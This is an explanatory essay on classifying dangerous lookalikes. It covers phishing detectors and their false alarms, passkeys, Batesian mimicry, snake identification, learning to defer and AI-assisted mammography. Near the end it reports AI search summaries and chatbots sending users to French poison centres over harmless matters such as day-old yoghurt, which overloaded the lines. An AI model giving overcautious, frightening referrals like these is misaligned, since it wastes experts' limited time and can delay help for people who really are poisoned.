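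Fluent writing doesn't necessarily help a phishing email get past a detector. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on human-written emails and tested them on phishing emails that language models had rewritten. Most of the detectors caught about as many of these as of the human-written ones.

### Genuine messages that look like phishing

Genuine messages can also look fraudulent. In *Thanks FedEx, This is Why we Keep Getting Phished*, Hunt, an Australian security expert, describes a text message that demanded payment for a parcel. It was urgent, had odd capital letters, named no currency and linked to a domain that didn't belong to FedEx. When Hunt asked the public about it, 87% of more than 4,000 people judged it suspicious. But the message was real, and the link led to a payment service run by an Australian bank. FedEx later emailed Hunt the full invoice for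 the parcel.

Doing, Barbaro and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank*, studied 50,000 emails that employees of a large bank had reported as suspicious between January 2022 and April 2023. About 35% were harmless and 26% were malicious. Most of the rest were the bank's own simulated phishing tests or dubious messages that staff were right to avoid. Training and simulations appeared to make staff report more harmless emails.

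These false alarms may cause employees to miss tasks, because the bank's system moves each reported email to the deleted folder. The reports may still be worthwhile if an unreported attack would do far more harm. The study's data can't be used to work out how often staff mistake genuine mail for phishing, because they don't include the number of genuine emails staff left alone.

Companies can make their own messages look less like phishing, much as drug makers can change a tablet's appearance. Malwarebytes' *When corporate communications look like a phish* criticises a template for workplace IT notices that has "Action Required" in large red letters and gives staff no way to check the sender.

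According to *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026), phishing detectors based on language models often flag genuine mail that is unusual in general but normal for the person who receives it. An invoice from a builder looks less suspicious if the recipient has been emailing that builder for months, so the paper's detector uses the recipient's past emails.

### Checking the brand against the web address

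Some detectors use a page's appearance only to work out which brand it imitates. Phishpedia, from 2021, is an early example:

1. It finds the logo in a screenshot and matches it to a list of known brands.
2. It looks up the web domains that the brand really uses.
3. If the page's own domain isn't one of them, it flags the page.

PhishIntention (2022) also checks whether the page asks for login details. This approach should catch a faithful copy more easily than a crude one, because the faithful copy's logo is easier to match.

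The main weakness is the list of brands. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, tested detectors on 19,131 phishing pages that imitated 253 brands, and on 243 genuine sites. The detectors' original lists covered only 53 of those brands. The table shows the results after the researchers added 190 more, alongside two language models that needed no list:

| Detector | Phishing pages flagged | Genuine sites flagged | Genuine sites rated "uncertain" |
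| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Phishpedia | 43.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| PhishIntention | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0% |

The language models caught more than twice as many phishing pages but raised more false alarms, often because a page asked for personal data, which genuine login pages also do. GPT-4.1 abstained on more than a fifth of the genuine sites. Its false-alarm rate of 2.9% is based on only 7 wrongly flagged sites, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%. Much more capable models have appeared since.

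### False alarms at realistic base rates

Nearly all the pages that people visit are genuine, so even a false-alarm rate of 2.9% produces many false alarms. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) point out in *PhreshPhish* that Phishpedia and several later detectors were tested on equal numbers of phishing and genuine pages. They built test sets with much lower shares of phishing and set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of the phishing pages. The table shows how many of the resulting alarms were correct. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training but trained GTE, a smaller language model, on phishing pages.

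| Share of pages that are phishing | Correct alarms, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct alarms, GTE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 78.6% | 85.8% |
| 1% | 41.5% | 54.3% |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| 0.05% | 3.9% | 8.9% |

Gemini's results imply that it flagged between 1% and 2% of genuine pages in every row, so it didn't get much worse at judging individual pages. But when only 1 page in 2,000 is phishing, that rate produces about 25 false alarms for each phishing page caught. For half the alarms to be correct, a detector that catches 90% of phishing pages could flag only about 1 in 2,200 genuine pages.

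By the cost rule, blocking every flagged page would still be right if a stolen password were more than 25 times as bad as a blocked genuine page. That may well be the case for a bank login but not for a newsletter subscription. The test may exaggerate the problem a little, because Dalton and colleagues removed some of the easiest pages and added genuine pages from brands that forgers often copy.

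A company can reduce the share of false alarms by screening addresses before the detector examines them. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads a page, inspects its images, follows its links and searches the web for more evidence. The model checks about 60,000 high-risk addresses a week. In a test on 2,765 suspicious addresses from social media, 19% of which were phishing, it caught 91.4% of the phishing addresses, and 92.6% of its alarms were correct.

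Those figures imply that the system flagged about 1.7% of the genuine addresses. If 1 address in 1,000 were phishing, about 5% of its alarms would be correct. The system is practical because an initial screening sends it only suspicious addresses, and an outside service checks its alarms. It can't catch phishing that the initial screening misses.

Email detectors have a further problem because genuine mail differs between organisations. Hakim and colleagues set the thresholds of trained classifiers to flag 1% of the genuine emails in an older public collection. On a newer collection, the same thresholds flagged 20% to 23%. A hospital receiving 10,000 genuine emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of the expected 100.

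The classifiers were still good at ranking phishing above genuine mail, so the fault was in the thresholds. The researchers' own detector, which scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing, caught 86.4% of phishing but flagged 5.4% of genuine emails. Llama 3.3 70B, a general language model not trained for the task, caught 83.7% and flagged only 0.2%. If 1 email in 1,000 were phishing, about 30% of Llama's alarms would be correct. An organisation with enough labelled mail of its own can avoid much of the problem by using that mail to set the threshold.

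### What a copy can't share

Appearance is the wrong feature for recognising phishing because a forger can copy everything on the screen. If the copy is perfect, the fake and genuine pages look the same, and a classifier that judges by appearance has only the base rates to go on. Urgency and spelling mistakes are also weak evidence, since honest companies sometimes send urgent or careless emails and forgers can write carefully. Researchers still use such features. For example, the 1,500 emails in *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) come with an urgency score and a count of spelling errors.

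A web domain is better evidence because only one owner controls it at a time. A forger can register a similar name but not the same one. But people find domains hard to read. The British consumer organisation Which? (2021) advises readers to find the first single slash in a web address and work backwards from it. Software can do this check more reliably.

Email providers check a sender's domain with three linked systems. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM adds a digital signature. According to the email security company Skysnag, a message passes the third system, DMARC, only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the sender address the recipient sees. The domain's owner can also publish a preference for how providers should handle mail that fails. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine,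 2026) sets out the current standard.

These checks make it much harder to send mail from a bank's exact domain, but a forger who owns a similar domain can pass all of them. Careless checks also cause false alarms. Hakim and colleagues looked up the domains of 180 genuine emails and 140 phishing emails. A strict reading of the records flagged 37 genuine emails, many from subdomains of organisations whose records were valid. Following the standards properly cut this to 13 and still flagged all 140 phishing emails. Some emails were old enough that their domains no longer existed, so current mail might give different results.

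Passwords have no such link to a domain, so anyone who learns one can use it. The US standards agency NIST classes them as not resistant to phishing. One-time codes are also vulnerable, because a fake page can pass a code to the real site before it expires. Hunt, who wrote about the FedEx message, fell for a phishing page in March 2025. TechSpot's *Troy Hunt, security expert and creator of HaveIBeenPwned, falls victim to phishing* reports his warning that one-time codes are useless against this kind of automated attack.

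A passkey replaces the password with a pair of digital keys tied to the site's domain:

1. When the user registers, their device creates the two keys. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends a random number.
3. The browser checks the site's domain, and the device signs the number only with the key for that domain.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature.

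On a fake page, the browser finds no passkey for the domain, so even a customer who is fooled has no password to type. Like a barcode on a box of pills, a passkey removes the need to judge by appearance. NIST's definition of phishing resistance, which the FIDO Alliance quotes, requires protection "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber". The alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, also carries a report that more than 500 million Amazon customers have enabled them.

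Several kinds of fraud remain. If a site still accepts passwords, a fake page can ask for one. A thief who takes over a colleague's email account can send messages from the right domain with a valid signature, so checking the domain won't reveal the fraud. Hakim and colleagues exclude such messages from their detector's scope. Criminals can also send harmful documents through genuine services. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) found two such emails, from WeTransfer and DocuSign, whose senders, addresses and certificates were all legitimate. Even when a passkey confirms that a customer is on the bank's real site, the person who asked for the transfer may be dishonest.

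### Harmless animals that look dangerous

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species gains protection by resembling a dangerous one. Many hoverflies, for example, have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp. The predator's usual mistake is a false alarm, in which it leaves a harmless insect alone. In phishing, the copy is the dangerous one, so anyone it fools makes a false-safe error.

Signal detection theory explains when such a resemblance protects the mimic. Let q be the share of lookalike prey that are dangerous, b the benefit of eating a harmless one, and c the harm from attacking a dangerous one. If the two species look identical, attacking pays only when:

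(1 − q)b > qc

If attacking a wasp harms a predator 10 times as much as eating a hoverfly benefits it, the predator should attack only when fewer than 1 in 11 of the insects are wasps.

Most mimics aren't perfect, so the predator can also use small differences in appearance. Suppose each insect's appearance has a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless insects and d for dangerous ones. The predator does best to attack when the score is below:

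threshold = d/2 + ln[(1 − q)b / (qc)] / d

The threshold falls as dangerous insects become more common or more harmful, so the predator leaves more of the harmless ones alone. The table gives three invented examples with d = 2.

| Share of insects that are dangerous | Harm c, if b = 1 | Harmless insects left alone | Dangerous insects attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 10 | 17% | 15% |
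| 10% | 100 | 58% | 1.4% |

Mimics lose most of their protection when they become common, unless the species they resemble is harmful enough to make up for it, so even a crude mimic can be safe if it resembles something deadly. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* also notes that mimics benefit less as their share of the population grows. In the simulations of *From Cues to Signals*, predators evolved to avoid prey with warning signs only if the prey were poisonous enough, and the prey had to be more poisonous when mimics were present.

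The same theory applies to people reading email. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype, and lower cognition* measured how well each participant separated phishing from safe mail in a set of 40 emails. This measure, d′, corresponds to d in the formula. Someone with a low d′ confuses the two kinds of email, but even someone who tells them apart well may trust too many or too few if their threshold is badly placed.

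Predators can also test their prey or look for other food. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* describes how predators may taste prey as a further check when its appearance becomes unreliable. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* finds that predators with plenty of other food have less need to find out whether prey with warning colours is dangerous. These predators lose little if they avoid harmless prey by mistake.

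### Identifying snakes

Snake species can be hard for image classifiers to tell apart. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) reports that there are more than 3,500 species, about 600 of them venomous, and that many look alike. Appearance within a species also varies with age, sex and place.

Location can help distinguish snakes that live in different regions. It probably helps less with mimics, because a harmless snake gains most from resembling a venomous one where predators meet both, so a range map may show both species in the same place.

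*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 system trained on 386,006 snake photographs that named the correct species 96.0% of the time and the correct genus 99.0% of the time. These overall figures don't show how many of the mistakes were venomous snakes classified as harmless.

SnakeCLEF, an annual contest, takes this error into account. One of its scores combines species recognition with accuracy on different kinds of confusion between venomous and harmless snakes. The other adds up penalties for mistakes such as calling a venomous snake harmless. *Transfer Learning with Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Snake Identification* (2024) gives these results from the 2024 contest:

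| Entry | Species named correctly | Combined score (higher is better) | Total penalty (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First place | 72.0% | 85.6 | 687 |
| Baseline | 39.9% | 67.0 | 1,861 |
| Fifteenth place | 0% | 39.7 | 3,790 |

The fifteenth entry scored almost 40 without naming any species correctly, so the combined score is hard to interpret alone. The total penalty is also ambiguous, because many minor mistakes can add up to as much as a few dangerous ones. A separate count of venomous snakes misclassified as harmless would be clearer.

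Developers can also weight these mistakes during training. *Watch out Venomous Snake Species* (2023) describes a contest entry that did this, then adjusted the network's answers to account for venomous species. It reports better results than the other entries that year, but because the entry used both methods, it is hard to tell how much the training contributed.

A person deciding whether to keep away from a snake needs to know only that it may be venomous. Once it has bitten someone, a doctor may need to know the species to choose the right antivenom, so confusing two venomous snakes is then a serious error too, even though it isn't a false-safe one.

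### How clean a boundary is "no attacker"?

Death caps and moles are clearly ordinary lookalikes, because they gain nothing when a classifier makes a mistake. Mimicry is less clear because, although nobody plans it, natural selection favours animals that predators mistake for dangerous ones. Over many generations, this exploits weaknesses in the predators' judgment much as an attacker exploits weaknesses in a classifier. For a photo app, though, a harmless snake that resembles a venomous one is an ordinary lookalike, because selection shaped the snake to deceive predators rather than the app.

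Asking whether the input would have been different for a different classifier is a better test for an adversarial attack than asking whether an attacker is present. A death cap would look the same whichever classifier examined it, and so would a bank page copied only to fool customers. If a forger keeps changing a page until a particular detector accepts it, the page depends on the detector and is an adversarial attack.

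A detector's success can also turn phishing into an attack on the model. Once a detector protects many customers, forgers have a reason to study it, and Chen and colleagues assume that they will. Dalton and colleagues test detectors on pages collected after the training pages, which measures how well the detectors cope with new phishing. This test can't measure how forgers will respond to a detector that nobody has used yet, so developers also need to test it against people who are trying to defeat it.

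## What happens after the model abstains

Abstaining prevents harm only if the next person or test can settle the case, or if the user acts safely in the meantime. The cost rule set the same penalty for every referral and relied on an expert who is almost always right. Real experts find some cases harder than others, have limited time, and may misinterpret an abstention.

### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to take account of whoever handles the cases it passes on. An ordinary reject option gives the model the same penalty for every case it passes on. In learning to defer, the penalty depends on how well the expert would do on that case. In one of the paper's examples, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it would normally pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse,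 the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when all errors are equally bad and asking the expert is free:

defer if P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(most likely class | x)

The expert may have evidence that the model lacks, such as a mushroom's smell, so the left side can be high even when the photograph is ambiguous. Their method adds "defer" to the network's list of possible outputs:

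1. Record the true label and the expert's answer for each training case.
2. Train the network to give the true label a high probability.
3. If the expert was right, also train it to give "defer" a high probability.
4. Hand over a new case if "defer" scores at least as high as every label.

The test used CIFAR-10 pictures and a simulated expert, whose answers were drawn from the human votes in CIFAR-10H. The expert alone was right about 95.2% of the time, and the combined system 96.3%, but the system passed 48% of the pictures to the expert. A simpler method, which estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately, was 95.1% accurate and passed on only 21%, less than half as much work for the expert.

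Training a model to complement an expert also has a risk. A small network can do better overall by giving up accuracy on cases the expert handles well, which Mozannar and Sontag count as an advantage. But if the expert is unavailable, a mushroom app trained this way may do worst on the species it was supposed to hand over.

### When the expert is weak on the same cases

Suppose an app receives 1,000 photographs and abstains on 100 that lie in a confusable region. It would have made 35 errors on those, and it makes 5 on the other 900. An expert who looks at all 1,000 photographs makes 30 errors, or 3%. The benefit of deferral depends on where the expert's errors fall:

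| Who decides the 100 hard cases | Errors on those 100 | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | 35 | 40 |
| An expert whose errors are spread evenly | 3 | 8 |
| An expert who makes 25 of the 30 errors on these photographs | 25 | 30 |
| An expert who examines the whole mushroom | 1 | 6 |

If the expert struggles with the same photographs as the model, deferral prevents 10 errors. A developer who knew only the expert's average accuracy would expect it to prevent 32.

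The case in the third row may be common. In Cino and colleagues' study, dermatologists detected only about half of the melanomas among the pictures that every network got wrong. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar overlap for people looking for animals in pictures from wildlife cameras. Without seeing the model's answer, people correctly classified 66% of the pictures that the model got right but only 51% of those it got wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

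By Mozannar and Sontag's rule, the app should still defer in the third row, because the expert is right 75% of the time and the model 65%. But neither is accurate enough to justify eating the mushroom. With the losses from the earlier mushroom example, the forager should ask an expert who misses 5% of death caps only if the chance of a death cap is below about 0.16%, and should throw the mushroom away if it is higher.

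### Dividing the work in breast screening

Breast screening provides the best evidence on dividing cases between a model and experts. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), although most show no cancer.

Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC, an early system that learns when to accept an AI's reading and when to leave the decision to clinicians. It learns from the AI's confidence scores, the clinicians' opinions and the true diagnoses in past cases. A calculation from existing British screening records found that CoDoC would have given 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading, missed the same share of cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. No clinician responded to CoDoC's decisions in this test.

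Newer trials tested the idea on women as they came for screening. The French Institut national du cancer carries the summary of a trial with 31,301 women. Under the AI approach, an AI labelled low-risk mammograms normal without any radiologist reading them, and radiologists read the rest twice with AI support. Every mammogram also went through standard double reading for comparison. The AI approach cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the approach detected 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests.

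A screening program can find more cancers in total and still miss some in the mammograms that nobody reads. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used Norwegian records to estimate how many. If an AI had cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening found, or 1.8%. That is about one for every 6,700 examinations cleared. It would also have cleared the examinations that preceded 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists had not caught those either, so the 107 are a better estimate of the extra harm.

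A Swedish trial, MASAI, took a more cautious approach than the Spanish one. It saved less work, but a person still looked at every mammogram. The AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that among more than 105,000 women, randomly assigned to screening with or without AI, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* adds that reading work fell by 44% and detection rose by 29%, with no increase in false alarms.

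These results depend on a threshold that suits the hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. With a badly set threshold, the model can clear too many women who have cancer or send radiologists more cases than they can read. Radiologists can call a woman back for more images or a biopsy, but someone who receives only a forager's photograph can't collect more evidence.

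### Should the model show its best guess?

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide as they would have without the model. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 people and 80 pictures on which a model had abstained. Each picture came with no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's tentative label, or both the note and the label.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suspect that this message made people concentrate harder. When the message also included the model's label, such as "no animal", accuracy was only about 59%, judging from the averages they report.

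The label did harm because people followed it most when they were unsure themselves. Compared with no message, seeing only the label raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the label was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. By those figures, showing the label helps only if the model is right on more than about 63% of the cases it defers. The researchers had chosen pictures so that the model was right on half of them. It was right on 58% of all the pictures it deferred, so showing the label would still have done slight harm. The researchers don't expect the same pattern in every task.

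Giving no label can cause a different problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with severe breathing trouble, using the records of real cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination. For one group, an AI gave a prediction for every condition. For the other, it hid its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI had a prediction to hide:

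| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments omitted | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstaining removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. They may also have focused on the conditions the AI did mention. Omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and training.

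With deadly lookalikes, the fatal error is failing to recognize the harmful one. An app that says "I can't identify this" might lead a forager to forget about death caps, while one that says "probably a field mushroom, but don't rely on this" might encourage the forager to eat it. A message that names the dangerous possibility instead of the most likely one could avoid both problems. Neither experiment tested such a message, and it would probably cause more false alarms, as the uncertainty chart did for the pharmacists in Lester and colleagues' study. An app that refers a find to an expert could also hide its guess until the expert has recorded an opinion.

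### When caution overloads the experts

An AI tool that tells everyone to call an expert can leave the expert too busy for the people in danger. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), a November report from the news agency AFP, describes this happening at French poison centres. The head of the Paris centre said activity had risen sharply, at times more than doubling, since 23 July, when Google introduced AI-written summaries in its search results in France. At least half of the callers said they had consulted Google, ChatGPT or a similar tool. People asked about yoghurt one day past its date and a salad that had contained a slug. Some apologised for calling about something that seemed harmless, but said the AI had frightened them and given them the number.

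Calls in July and August rose by 51% in Bordeaux, 33% in Lyon, 22% in Toulouse and 78% in Marseille, where the increase later reached 140%. The Marseille centre gets about 40 calls an hour between 6:30 and 10 p.m., and one person covers the night. It has a single line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. In October the centres asked the health ministry for €2 million a year to cope.

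AI is a likely cause of much of the increase, given the timing and the callers' accounts. But people searched the web before July too, so some who mentioned an AI tool would have called anyway. The report also doesn't cover how many of the extra callers had been poisoned, or whether delays harmed any patients.

The overload shows that a referral does more harm as the line gets busier. A call that takes the caller five minutes may also delay someone else's antidote. If missing a poisoning is 1,000 times as bad as a needless call, people should call whenever the chance of poisoning is above about 0.1%. If a crowded line makes each needless call ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 1%. The risk to someone who has eaten an unidentified wild mushroom could exceed either threshold, but the risk from day-old yoghurt would not.

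Needless warnings can also cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because most are false. If calls double while real poisonings stay the same, tired staff have to find the same number of urgent calls among twice as many. Users may also learn to ignore warnings, including the kind that made the chat models safer in Quesma's mushroom test.

Discouraging calls in general would be dangerous too. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции* that doctors are afraid to discourage calls because they could miss a poisoning. Yophy (2026) stresses in *Google et ChatGPT* that the centres' alert should not deter anyone who really suspects one. The centres are considering a recorded message that asks callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours. That would suit most of the yoghurt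 callers, but someone who has eaten a death cap usually feels well for at least six hours, so the message would need to ask about wild mushrooms before asking about symptoms.

The centres are also considering adding more information to their websites and asking AI companies to stop their tools from recommending a call every time. Belgian centres have already changed their website, but it is too early to tell whether that helped.

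### What a useful abstention says

A useful abstention message names the dangerous class that is still possible, the feature that is missing and who can check it. For the mushroom photographed from above, an app could display: "This could be a death cap. Don't eat it. The photo doesn't show the base of the stem, so dig up the whole mushroom and take it to a mushroom adviser. If anyone has eaten some, call a poison centre now."

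The last two instructions give different contacts because a person who has eaten the mushroom shouldn't wait for an adviser's opening hours, while a forager who hasn't eaten it doesn't need the poison centre's emergency line.

The expert needs the right information too. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends learning to defer so that a system chooses both the expert and the information to send, taking into account the cost of each. A mushroom adviser might need the intact stem, while a doctor might need the time of the meal and a list of the poisonous species that match the photographs.

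Developers shouldn't rely on a model to work out what information is missing, since the models in RealBirdID often gave the wrong reason for abstaining. It is safer to write the request to the user in advance for each dangerous pair. For example, the system could ask to see the base of the stem to tell a death cap from a field mushroom, or ask for a spore print to tell a death cap from a straw mushroom.
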